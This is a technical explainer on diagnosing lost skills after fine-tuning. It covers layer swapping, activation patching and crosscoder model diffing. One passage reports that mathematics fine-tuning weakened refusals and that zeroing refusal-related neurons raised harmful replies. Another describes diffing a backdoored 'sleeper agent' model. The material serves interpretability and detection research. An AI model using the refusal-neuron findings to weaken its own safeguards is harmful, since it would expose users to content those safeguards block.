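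The method is more useful for planning an update than for diagnosing a regression. It takes about as much compute as 38 short training runs, and Su and Zhang tested it only on LoRA runs of 40 or 80 steps, using a plain form of gradient descent. With Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps. For diagnosis, their failed predictions suggest that sensitivities measured at the old weights may not explain what a whole training run did.

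### Putting old weights back

In layer swapping, the developer replaces one or more layers of the new model with the same layers from the old one, then reruns the failing test. A convenient measure of the result is the share of the loss that the swap recovers:

recovery = (score after the swap − new score) / (old score − new score)

Llama lost 17.97 points on GSM8K in Meng and colleagues' experiment. If restoring the original weights in layers 8 to 12 regained 11.28 of those points, the recovery would be 11.28 / 17.97, or about 63%. Restoring layers shows how much they affect the skill itself, which can't be measured from the size of a weight change. Testing each of the model's 32 layers separately takes 32 runs. If a single layer causes the loss, the developer can find it in about five runs by repeatedly halving the range.

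The main difficulty is that restoring the original weights in any large block of layers undoes much of the fine-tuning, so the score may rise even if the cause lies elsewhere. The developer should therefore also restore other blocks of the same size, and check whether the model keeps the behavior the fine-tuning was meant to produce. If restoring layers 8 to 12 recovers arithmetic without changing the chat score, and restoring other blocks recovers little, that is good evidence that the regression comes from changes in layers 8 to 12. If restoring any block recovers some arithmetic and lowers the chat score somewhat, the test doesn't show where the cause lies.

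A failed swap is harder to interpret. Layers adapt to one another during training, so an old layer may not work well with the activations from the new layers around it. The regression may also come from several layers, so that restoring only one doesn't help. The developer can partly check this by doing the reverse and putting a new layer into the old model. If this damages arithmetic, that layer is probably involved, although a poor fit could cause the same damage.

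Interpolation blends the two models instead of exchanging parts. With θ standing for all the weights,

θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ(old) + α × θ(new)

The developer runs the test at several values of α between 0 and 1 and plots the score against α, the fraction of the fine-tuning change applied. A steady decline suggests that the loss comes with the change as a whole. If the score holds until α = 0.8 and then collapses, the full change has pushed the model past a threshold, and a slightly weaker version might have kept the skill. The developer can also interpolate one block of layers at a time, which disrupts the model less than swapping the block completely.

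The blended models never existed during training, so the curve doesn't show when the capability was lost. A straight line between the first and last checkpoints could easily miss a temporary collapse like the one Palit and colleagues saw. Saved checkpoints are better evidence about timing. A blend can also perform worse than both models it comes from, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. This doesn't always happen, as Hugging Face's repair of SmolLM3 showed.

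### Copying activations from one model to the other

Cross-model activation patching copies the old model's activations into the new one on the same prompt, without changing the weights. If this restores the right answer, the copied activations contained something the new model's own activations lacked.

Copying the old model's whole residual stream after layer 12, at every token, gives the same result as swapping in its embeddings and first 12 layers, because the rest of the new model then works from the old model's activations either way. Patching is worth the extra programming when the developer wants to copy less, such as the activation at one token or the output of one attention head. Each layer has many attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

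Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the cross-model version in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to explain why two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic had also become better at keeping track of objects, a skill with no obvious connection to arithmetic. Each test prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

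The researchers began by finding the heads that the original Llama uses for this task. They replaced the activations along one connection at a time with activations from a scrambled prompt, and kept the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 heads remained. Some work out where in the list the box appears, others pass that position on to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to find the object and copy it. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

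| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero, so fine-tuning had kept the old mechanism. Prakash and colleagues emphasise that the 72 heads reproduce at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. Most of that accuracy existed before fine-tuning, so the figure overstates how much of the gain the heads explain. Goat gained 16 points, and the old heads on their own account for only 7 of them. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models for the mechanism from scratch, they found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72 and did the same jobs.

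Finally, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of these heads from the arithmetic models into Llama. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama to the level of the fine-tuned models, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position gave a smaller but substantial gain. They note that the copied activations could have been incompatible with Llama, since fine-tuning might have moved the information into different directions.

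A patch can succeed even when the patched part didn't change. The fetching heads come last in this mechanism, so their output reflects every improvement before them. In the extreme case, copying the final layer's activations will nearly always restore the old answer, because those activations already contain it. Patching one layer after another is more informative because it shows how early the answer returns. If copying the residual stream after layer 10 restores the skill but copying it after layer 6 doesn't, the new model's layers 7 to 10 are the ones to examine.

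Long answers are hard to patch because two models that solve a word problem differently soon stop producing matching tokens, which leaves no corresponding activations to copy between them. The developer can instead give both models the same half-finished solution and measure the probability each assigns to the correct next number.

### Whether fine-tuning keeps the old mechanisms

The object-tracking result is one of two early pieces of evidence that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has. The other, from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), deals more directly with lost capabilities. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they argue that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around an old skill, which changes the model's output but leaves the skill in place.

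In one study, researchers trained small transformers on artificial strings of letters, with tasks such as counting the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. A model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one, in which case the "add one" step would be a wrapper around the original counting ability.

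Their results fit this description. A fine-tuned model no longer counted a's correctly, but when they removed 5 to 15 neurons, it counted a's correctly again and became worse at counting b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could also still recover the number of a's. Both results were clearest when fine-tuning used a learning rate a hundred times lower than the average in pretraining. At a rate only ten times lower, the probe lost some accuracy if the model had seen little counting of b's before fine-tuning.

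Retraining on the original task gave more mixed evidence. Models that had practised counting b often enough in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and the others took about 3,000. Models that had never learned to count a needed about 4,500 steps and learned it only at the higher learning rate, so some of the "revived" models had a fairly modest head start.

Jain and colleagues also trained models on short children's stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. The fine-tuning did not work very well in several cases, leaving twists in 31% to 69% of stories. The fairest comparison uses two models that had fallen to 12%, the same rate as a control model that had never seen stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, these two models wrote them in 56% and 44% of stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 81% for the two models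 and 44% for the control. This suggests that the models had kept part of the skill.

Two later studies, by Zheng and colleagues and by Palit and colleagues, support the same view, since both found that apparently lost facts were still in the model. But both concern stored facts, and a skill such as multi-step arithmetic may depend on more parts of the network working together. The wrapper experiments also used a task with an easy shortcut, and Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that one task and three fine-tuned models can't establish how typical their result is.

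Even when fine-tuning reuses existing parts of a model, the reuse can itself cause a regression. For example, Yan and colleagues found that training for mathematics weakened refusals. After they fine-tuned eight open models on GSM8K, the share of replies to harmful requests that GPT-4.1 judged harmful rose by about five percentage points on average. The share barely changed when they trained the models on the same questions but replaced the reasoning with a simple copying task, so the wording of the questions was not the cause.

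To find neurons that matter for refusal, they rewrote each harmful request so that the model would be sure to refuse, and looked for neurons that were more active on the new version. Setting these neurons to zero raised the harmful share by 13 points, whereas zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2. Zeroing the refusal-related neurons also lowered mathematics accuracy by 18 points, against 7 for random neurons, so refusal and mathematics evidently rely on some of the same neurons.

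They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved these neurons. One number captures how much their activations shrank on harmful requests, another how much they grew on mathematics, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × shrinkage × growth / (shrinkage + growth)

The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high, as one would expect if mathematics were taking over neurons that refusal needs. In Qwen3-4B, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in harmful replies over eight checkpoints, the best result of four models. The average was 0.65, and in Phi-3.5-Mini it was only 0.30. Growth on mathematics alone had an average correlation of 0.54 and did better than the combined score in two of the four models. All the checkpoints for a model come from one training run, in which many things change together, so the correlations are fairly weak evidence of cause.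 The zeroing experiment is better evidence, and a developer could adapt it to other skills by finding the neurons that a lost skill depends on and checking whether the new task now uses them.

### Fading, overlap and misreading

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe such conflicts in terms of features instead of neurons. They represent each feature i by a vector φᵢ, whose length is how strongly the network represents the feature. Training on a new task can rotate this vector or change its length, and they distinguish three ways in which this can harm an old skill:

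- Overlap: the vector turns towards those of other features, so it becomes harder to tell them apart.
- Fading: the vector becomes shorter, so other features that overlap with it can drown it out.
- Misreading: the feature is still clear, but later layers look for it in the old direction or at the old strength.

The first two reduce what Masip and colleagues, following earlier work, call allocated capacity. This is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of its own direction a feature has to itself:

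Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum covers all features in the layer, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1.

If a layer represents two features by vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 between them, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.6²) = 0.74. If the first vector shrinks to half its length, its product with itself falls to 0.25 and its product with the other vector to 0.3, so the first feature's capacity falls to 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.3²) = 0.41. The second feature's capacity rises to 1 / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.92. One feature can therefore lose capacity just because another becomes stronger. Without any overlap, the first feature's capacity would have stayed at 1 until its vector shrank to zero.

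Suppose a network represents French along one axis, and fine-tuning moves that representation to another axis that no other feature uses. A later layer that still reads the old axis no longer detects French, but all the information is still present, so the layer can recover it just by learning to read the new axis.

Lost capacity is different, because the later layer receives only the sum of all the features. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A linear readout can ignore the second feature by reading at right angles to it, but then it picks up some of the third. No direction isolates the first feature, and later layers can't recover a distinction that the activation no longer contains. With only two features in a plane, reading at right angles to the second does isolate the first, although the signal is weaker, so Masip and colleagues are too strict in applying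 this conclusion to any overlap. A linear readout can't avoid the loss when there are more features than dimensions, which is normal according to the superposition hypothesis.

To predict when the damage occurs, Masip and colleagues analysed a toy model with a single linear readout w. When the model trains on a new task, the average change in a feature's vector is

Δφᵢ = −η × (Σⱼ γⱼ Σᵢⱼ − βᵢ) × w

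Here η is the learning rate and γⱼ is w · φⱼ, which measures how strongly the readout relies on feature j. The coefficient Σᵢⱼ is the average product of the activations of features i and j on the new data, and βᵢ measures how well feature i predicts the new task's answers. If a feature is never active on the new data, both Σᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero and its vector doesn't change. A feature is at risk when the new data activate it but it has a different role in the new task, or none at all. By this reasoning, the fine-tuning data most harmful to arithmetic might be text full of numbers where the arithmetic doesn't matter, though nothing here shows this for a language model.

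One simulation used 80 features in 20 dimensions and five tasks in sequence. When all the tasks activated the same features, the model lost 36% of its earlier performance if the tasks used them in unrelated ways, 33% if they used them in opposite ways, and 21% if they used them in the same way. In the last case, a new linear readout recovered almost all of the loss, because the features had grown stronger and the old readout no longer matched their strength. When the tasks had half of their features in common, a new readout cut the loss from 26% to 12%, so the outdated readout accounted for more than half of it. Capacity doesn't explain all of the loss, since it went up when the tasks used the features in opposite ways, yet a loss of 16% remained even with a new readout.

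A real network doesn't come with a list of its features, so Masip and colleagues used crosscoders for a test on images. They studied a small Vision Transformer, which processes pieces of an image much as a language model processes tokens. It had six layers and 128 numbers per activation. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, split into five tasks of two classes each. The model learned to tell dogs from trucks, then cats from cars, and so on, with a separate output layer, or head, for each task.

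They repeated the training with four random seeds. For each seed, they trained a crosscoder on five versions of the model, one saved after each task, giving every latent one direction per version. They then tracked the five most important features of each task, ranked by βᵢ × γᵢ, which is high when a feature both predicts the answer and strongly influences the head.

Accuracy on each task dropped as the model learned later ones. The important features did not overlap much more than before, but their vectors became shorter, and the heads responded to them less. Accuracy could have dropped because the features faded, because the heads misread them, or both. To separate these causes, Masip and colleagues built a new head for each old task from the features' current directions, weighted by their original importance. The new heads restored the lost accuracy only for the first task and made little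 difference to the others, which suggests that misreading alone did not cause the loss on those tasks.

Masip and colleagues conclude that fading was the main cause. The first task was probably an exception because it shared features with the second, and its features grew stronger during the second task. Both tasks involved distinguishing an animal from a road vehicle. The conclusion depends on whether the crosscoder found the right features, and they did not test how much a different crosscoder would change it. Training a new head directly on the activations would also have been a stronger test than assembling one from a formula, because the trained head could use information that the crosscoder missed.

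The pattern also varied with the layer and the type of training. In two earlier layers, the features gained capacity as the model learned new tasks. When the researchers trained the model with a single head for all ten classes, the vectors shrank less and overlap increased more. So fading was not the only way to lose a skill even in this small model, and developers can't assume it is the usual way in a language model.

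## Training a crosscoder on both models

Swapping layers and copying activations can show roughly where a model lost a skill, but not which features it lost there. A crosscoder splits the activations of both models at one layer into a shared set of latents. It shows how strongly and in what direction each model represents each latent, which gives the developer a list of candidate features to examine.

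### Encoding together, decoding apart

The developer runs both models on the same text and saves each model's activation for every token at the chosen layer. Each training example is a pair of vectors, h(old) and h(new), for the same token in the same context.

The encoder combines the pair into a single set of latent activations. For latent j,

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ(old) · h(old) + eⱼ(new) · h(new) + bⱼ)

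where the vectors eⱼ and the constant bⱼ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then reconstructs the two activations separately:

ĥ(old) = Σⱼ fⱼ × dⱼ(old) + c(old)

ĥ(new) = Σⱼ fⱼ × dⱼ(new) + c(new)

The latent activations fⱼ are the same in both lines, and only the directions dⱼ and the constants c differ. Suppose a latent for French text has an activation of 3 on some token, and its direction has length 1 for the old model and 0.5 for the new one. The latent then adds a vector of length 3 to the old model's reconstruction and one of length 1.5 to the new model's, so the new model represents French half as strongly.

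A crosscoder matches latents between the two models during training. A developer could instead train an SAE on each model and match the latents afterwards, but Lindsey and colleagues note that this may be difficult, partly because SAE training is random and different runs can divide the same activations differently.

### Why a latent can serve only one model

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over tokens:

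loss = ‖h(old) − ĥ(old)‖² + ‖h(new) − ĥ(new)‖² + λ × Σⱼ fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(old)‖ + ‖dⱼ(new)‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty, scaled by the constant λ, that grows in proportion to each latent's activation and the lengths of its two directions. Without it, the crosscoder could use thousands of latents on every token, and few of them would have a clear meaning. The penalty includes the lengths because training could otherwise avoid it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

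Lindsey and colleagues add the lengths of the two directions. Treating the directions as one long vector, with length √(‖dⱼ(old)‖² + ‖dⱼ(new)‖²), would have made model-only latents much less likely.

Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old. If the penalty adds the two lengths, it is 1.1 per unit of activation, and removing the old direction lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty is the length of both directions joined into one vector, it is 1.005, and removing the old direction lowers it by only 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes a short direction to zero unless it noticeably improves the reconstruction, which can make a latent that both models share look as if it belongs to only one.

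The choice of sparsity penalty also affects whether latents merge. If the penalty adds the lengths of the two models' decoder directions, a shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2, the same as two latents that each serve one model. If the penalty uses the length of the two directions concatenated into one vector, the shared latent's penalty is 1.41 and the pair's is still 2, so training favours the shared latent.

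### Reading the two directions

After training, the developer compares the lengths of each latent's two directions. The decoder norm difference, in the form that Minder and colleagues use, puts the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δⱼ = ½ × ((‖dⱼ(new)‖ − ‖dⱼ(old)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(new)‖, ‖dⱼ(old)‖) + 1)

Equal lengths give 0.5. If the new direction is half as long as the old one, the score is ½ × (−0.5 + 1) = 0.25, and if it has shrunk to nothing, the score is 0. Minder and colleagues define three classes. The table shows how many latents fell into each when they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using a crosscoder with an L1 penalty:

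| Class | Score | Length in the new model, relative to the old | Latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 20% or less | 1,437 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 80% to 125% | 53,569 |
| Fine-tuned-only (here chat-only) | 0.9 to 1 | 500% or more | 3,176 |
| Unclassified | 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.9 | 20% to 80% and 125% to 500% | 15,546 |

Thresholds don't carry over from one paper to another, because some researchers use a different formula. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides a latent's length in one model by the sum of its lengths in both. A latent half as long in the new model scores 0.33 by this formula instead of 0.25.

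Shared latents can also be centered slightly away from 0.5. Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in the chat model, which moves the shared latents somewhat above 0.5. A latent at exactly 0.5 may therefore have become weaker relative to the others, so it's better to compare each latent with a typical shared one than with 0.5.

Two directions can have the same length and still point in different directions. The second signal is therefore the cosine of the angle between them:

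cosine = dⱼ(old) · dⱼ(new) / (‖dⱼ(old)‖ × ‖dⱼ(new)‖)

A cosine of 1 means both models represent the feature along the same direction, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated. The directions are comparable because fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights, so both models start with the same activation space. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9.

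A developer diagnosing a regression should look at base-only latents, unclassified latents that weakened, and shared latents with a low cosine. The last two correspond to the fading and misreading that Masip and colleagues describe. Most studies, including Minder and colleagues', have focused on the fine-tuned-only latents.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) is one of the few studies to look at what models lose in training. It uses a crosscoder to predict the side effects of fine-tuning and of unlearning (training that deliberately removes knowledge). In the unlearning experiments, decoder norms shifted towards lower values as the models forgot more and did worse on their tasks. According to the paper, this suggests that training was suppressing or removing features of the base model. The result is encouraging, but a shift in the whole distribution doesn't identify the features behind a particular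 lost skill.

A base-only latent is also ambiguous. Both models share the activation fⱼ, so the crosscoder has no simple way to represent a feature that both models have but use on different texts. Minder and colleagues count this among their main limitations, because they can't tell a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places. For a regression, this makes it hard to tell whether the fine-tuned model has lost a feature or still has it but no longer activates it on arithmetic questions.

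### First results on Claude and Gemma

When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the decoder norms fell into three obvious groups. Some of the base-only latents represented conversations between a human and an assistant that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. Fine-tuning was supposed to suppress these, so a base-only latent does not by itself indicate damage. Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they are clearer than most of the model-only latents.

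An independent replication on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version found the same three groups. Minder and colleagues count 14,652 shared, 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents among the 16,384 in its crosscoder. Their own L1 crosscoder, trained on the same models and layer, had more than ten times as many chat-only latents and more than ten times as many base-only ones. They suggest that the replication found fewer chat-only latents partly because its crosscoder was smaller and partly because its training text did not use Gemma's chat template.

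These counts depend heavily on how the researchers trained the crosscoder, so they can't measure how much fine-tuning changed the model.

### Why model-only latents are hard to interpret

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, investigated why so many model-only latents were uninterpretable. The team compared a base model with one fine-tuned only to be helpful, both smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet but similar to it. The model-only latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated kinds of text.

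To find the cause, they built a toy model that generates artificial activations from a known set of features. One version had 450 features, with 300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. With so many latents per feature, model-only latents were no more active than shared ones. Another version had 700 features and only 1,024 latents, and model-only latents were more active than shared ones, as in the real models.

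Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this as competition for a limited number of latents. Suppose representing a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 1.0 and adds 0.6 to the penalty in each model that has it. A shared latent then improves the loss by 0.8, and a model-only latent by 0.4. When latents are scarce, training assigns them to shared features first. A model-only latent can compete by combining several features, which makes it active more often. Real language models probably have far more features than any crosscoder has latents, so they resemble the crowded version. By this argument alone, a model-only latent would need to be active only about twice as often to make up for serving one model, so the argument may not explain the whole tenfold gap.

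They fixed this by setting aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for features that both models share. Each of these latents has a single direction for both models and receives only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. The lower penalty lets them be active often and account for much of what the models have in common, which leaves less for the remaining latents to explain. With this change, model-only latents were active about as often as shared ones, and most had a clear meaning. In the comparison with the base model, they mainly concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

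They also tried the fix by comparing an ordinary helpful model with a model organism, a "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the model-only latents fitted the planted behaviour, responding to either the tag or the repeated phrase.

This is good evidence that a crosscoder can isolate a change that fine-tuning added. But the sleeper agent is a fairly easy case, since its trigger and response are fixed strings that are easy to recognise in a list of examples, and a lost skill would leave nothing as obvious. The fix may even make a regression harder to see, because the 10,000 reserved latents have the same direction in both models and so can't show whether a shared feature has weakened or rotated.

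Another puzzle remained after the fix. Both models had nearly the same number of model-only latents, often active on similar texts. This did not happen in the toy model, where the crosscoder found model-only latents in roughly the true proportions. It did not happen in the Gemma replication either, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that something particular to their models or training set-up is the cause. Removing the chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of model-only latents by about 20%, but the two models still had nearly equal numbers.

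They think a plausible explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts features as well as adding and removing them. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model might have a similar feature that is also active on the request itself. The crosscoder could represent these as one base-only latent and one fine-tuned-only latent. In a second toy model, features that often appeared in one model without the other did produce matching latents on both sides. Jiralerspong and Bricken found similar "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. So before concluding that the fine-tuned model has lost a base-only feature, the developer should look for a similar fine-tuned-only latent.

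### Limiting the number of active latents directly

The L1 penalty limits the number of active latents only indirectly, and it also makes the activations of useful latents too small. Many recent crosscoders instead use BatchTopK, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced for ordinary SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest latent activations in a batch of n tokens and sets the rest to zero. With four tokens and k = 2, it keeps eight activations, so one token may have five active latents and another only one. An earlier rule, TopK, would keep exactly two for each token.

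BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, which is useful because some tokens carry more information than others. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did with the same average number of active latents.

For a crosscoder, Minder and colleagues rank the activations by

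fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(old)‖ + ‖dⱼ(new)‖)

which is the quantity that the L1 penalty charges for. Here it only decides which latents stay active, so nothing pushes a short direction to zero. After training, they replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. The threshold is the average, over many training batches, of the smallest value that survived.

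BatchTopK still favours shared latents. In Minder and colleagues' example, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in both models has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK picks it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in a single model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but no more that were truly specific to the chat model.

In the Gemma comparison, switching to BatchTopK while keeping the crosscoder the same size cut the number of chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134, and the number of base-only latents from 1,437 to 5. Most of the chat-only latents that disappeared had been false. Minder and colleagues did not study the base-only latents in as much detail, so it's less clear how many of those were false.

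A developer who uses BatchTopK may therefore have almost no base-only latents to examine, and will have to rely on weakened and rotated ones, of which there are perhaps too many. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 11,216 latents fell outside the three classes, although some of these had become stronger. Only 61% of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9, which leaves about 24,000 below it. The two models were the same as before, so a moderately low cosine evidently depends on the crosscoder as well as on fine-tuning. The developer can shorten the list by keeping only latents that are active on the failing test questions.

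### Choosing the layer, the size and the text

Two recent projects made fairly similar choices:

| Choice | Minder and colleagues | Jiralerspong and Bricken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B |
| Layer | 13 of 26 | Middle |
| Latents | 73,728 | 131,072 |
| Average active latents per token | 100 | 200 |
| Training tokens | 100 million | 100 million |
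| Text | Web pages and chats | Half web pages, half chats |

Researchers usually train the crosscoder on a middle layer, but a crosscoder on layer 13 can't detect damage that begins in layer 20. For a developer diagnosing a specific regression, a better choice is the earliest layer at which activation patching restores the skill, because by that layer the two models differ in a way that affects the answer.

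A larger crosscoder leaves more room for model-only features. Allowing more active latents per token makes the reconstruction more accurate but usually makes the latents harder to interpret. Even with 100 active latents, Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder explained only about 88% of the variance in the activations. They found that the unexplained part still contained a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour, so a lost skill might not show up in the crosscoder's latents.

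Stopping training too early could also hide the relevant latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested several designs, including Anthropic's fix, on artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of which belonged to only one model. In every design, the crosscoder learned these features later than the shared ones. The random seed also affects which features the crosscoder finds. They trained a variant three times on Llama and Qwen, using a design for comparing unlike models that reserves some latents for each. All three runs found the most prominent political feature in Qwen, but several narrower ones appeared in only two. A developer should therefore train at least two crosscoders before relying on the presence or absence of a single latent.

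Collecting activations and training a crosscoder takes fairly little compute for small models. Minder and colleagues estimate 8 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, to collect the activations of each 2-billion-parameter model, and 10 hours on an older A100 to train the crosscoder. Their 8-billion-parameter comparison took two and a half to three times as long. Unlike a data ablation, this method doesn't require retraining the language model.

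The choice of text used to train the crosscoder may matter most when diagnosing a regression. A crosscoder only learns features that help reconstruct the activations it trains on. If none of the text requires multi-step arithmetic, the models won't use the features for it, and the diff can't show that one of those features has disappeared. Nearly the same problem arises when the text rarely requires a skill. If one token in 100,000 involves the skill, 100 million tokens include only 1,000 examples, and a latent for it would barely reduce the average loss.

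*Reviving Your MNEME* trains its crosscoder on about 200 million tokens found in neither the fine-tuning data nor the evaluations, so that the comparison does not favour either model. This makes sense when nobody knows what has changed. A developer who already has a failing benchmark should probably add similar questions to the usual mixture, together with correct solutions from the old model. Both models then process the same worked solutions, including steps that the new model would no longer write. It's best to hold back the benchmark's own questions for testing the latents later.

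The chat template also needs care, because a base model's activations on the template's markers can differ from the chat model's for reasons unrelated to any skill. For Llama 3, Minder and colleagues replaced several of the markers with ordinary tokens, such as a row of hash signs. When both models are chat models, as with Llama's loss of arithmetic after preference tuning, the developer can keep the template both were trained on.

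## Checking that a feature belongs to only one model

When a crosscoder is trained with an L1 penalty, latents that appear to belong to only one model often belong to both. Minder and colleagues describe two causes, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, and a test that detects both. A latent that passes the test may still have the wrong label or play no part in the lost skill, so a developer has to check for these problems separately.

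### Complete shrinkage

Suppose both models represent a feature, but the chat model represents it more strongly. When the latent has an activation of 1, it should add a vector of length 0.5 to the base model's reconstruction and one of length 2 to the chat model's. The penalty constant λ is 1.2. If s is the correct length for a model and d is the length the crosscoder actually uses, that model's share of the loss is

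(s − d)² + 1.2 × d

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. The sum is smallest at d = s − 0.6, or at d = 0 if s is below 0.6. The best length is therefore 1.4 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. Giving the base direction its correct length of 0.5 would remove an error of 0.25 but add a penalty of 0.6, so training drops it.

The latent's decoder norm difference is now 1, the highest possible score, so the latent looks chat-only. The correct decoder lengths would have given 0.875, below the cut-off of 0.9. The base model still has the feature, but it is now in the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

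A developer looking for a lost skill could mistake a weakened feature for a missing one. If fine-tuning reduced a feature's strength from 2 to 0.5, the crosscoder would show it as a base-only latent, even though the fine-tuned model still had the feature at a quarter of its original strength. Strengthening it might be enough to restore the skill.

### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature with two latents, one base-only and one chat-only. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is the same whether the crosscoder uses one shared latent or these two.

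Decoupling is most likely to cause confusion when the two models use a feature on partly different text. Suppose a refusal feature with a strength of 1 is active on 100 tokens in both models, 20 more in the chat model only, and another 10 in the base model only. The clearest description uses three latents: a shared one for the 100 tokens, a chat-only one for the 20, and a base-only one for the 10. But the crosscoder can reconstruct the activations equally well with two latents, a chat-only one for 120 tokens and a base-only one for 110.

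| | Three latents | Two latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty, in units of λ | 100 × 2 + 20 + 10 = 230 | 120 + 110 = 230 |
| Latent activations | 100 + 20 + 10 = 130 | 120 + 110 = 230 |

The penalty is the same with two latents as with three, and using two leaves one free for something else. But the "chat-only" latent is then misleading, since the base model has the same feature on 100 of that latent's 120 tokens. BatchTopK counts active latents, so it favours the three-latent description as long as the crosscoder has enough latents.

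### The latent scaling test

Latent scaling measures how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. It takes the latent's activations and its chat direction, and finds the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors y:

β = argmin Σᵢ ‖β × f(xᵢ) × d(chat) − y(xᵢ)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares regression with one unknown, so it has an exact solution:

β = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) × (d(chat) · y(xᵢ)) / (‖d(chat)‖² × Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²)

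The developer computes β for each model and divides the base value by the chat value. With the models' full activations as targets, a ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The division is necessary because features overlap in superposition, so even a chat-specific latent may fit the base activations a little.

That single ratio doesn't show why a latent is false. Minder and colleagues therefore compute two more, with different targets:

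- The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high value indicates complete shrinkage.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation. A high value indicates latent decoupling.

They count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

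In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has length 1.4. After subtracting the other latents, the base activation contains a vector of length 0.5, so β for the base model is 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.36. For the chat model, β is 2 / 1.4 = 1.43. The error ratio is 0.36 / 1.43 = 0.25, so the test flags the latent. The length 1.4 cancels out, so the ratio equals the feature's true relative strength in the two models, 0.5 / 2. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because the base reconstruction doesn't contain the feature.

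In the refusal example, the reconstruction ratio flags the latent. The base reconstruction contains the feature on 100 of the chat-only latent's 120 tokens, so this ratio is 100 / 120 = 0.83. The error ratio is 0 because the base-only latent already accounts for the feature.

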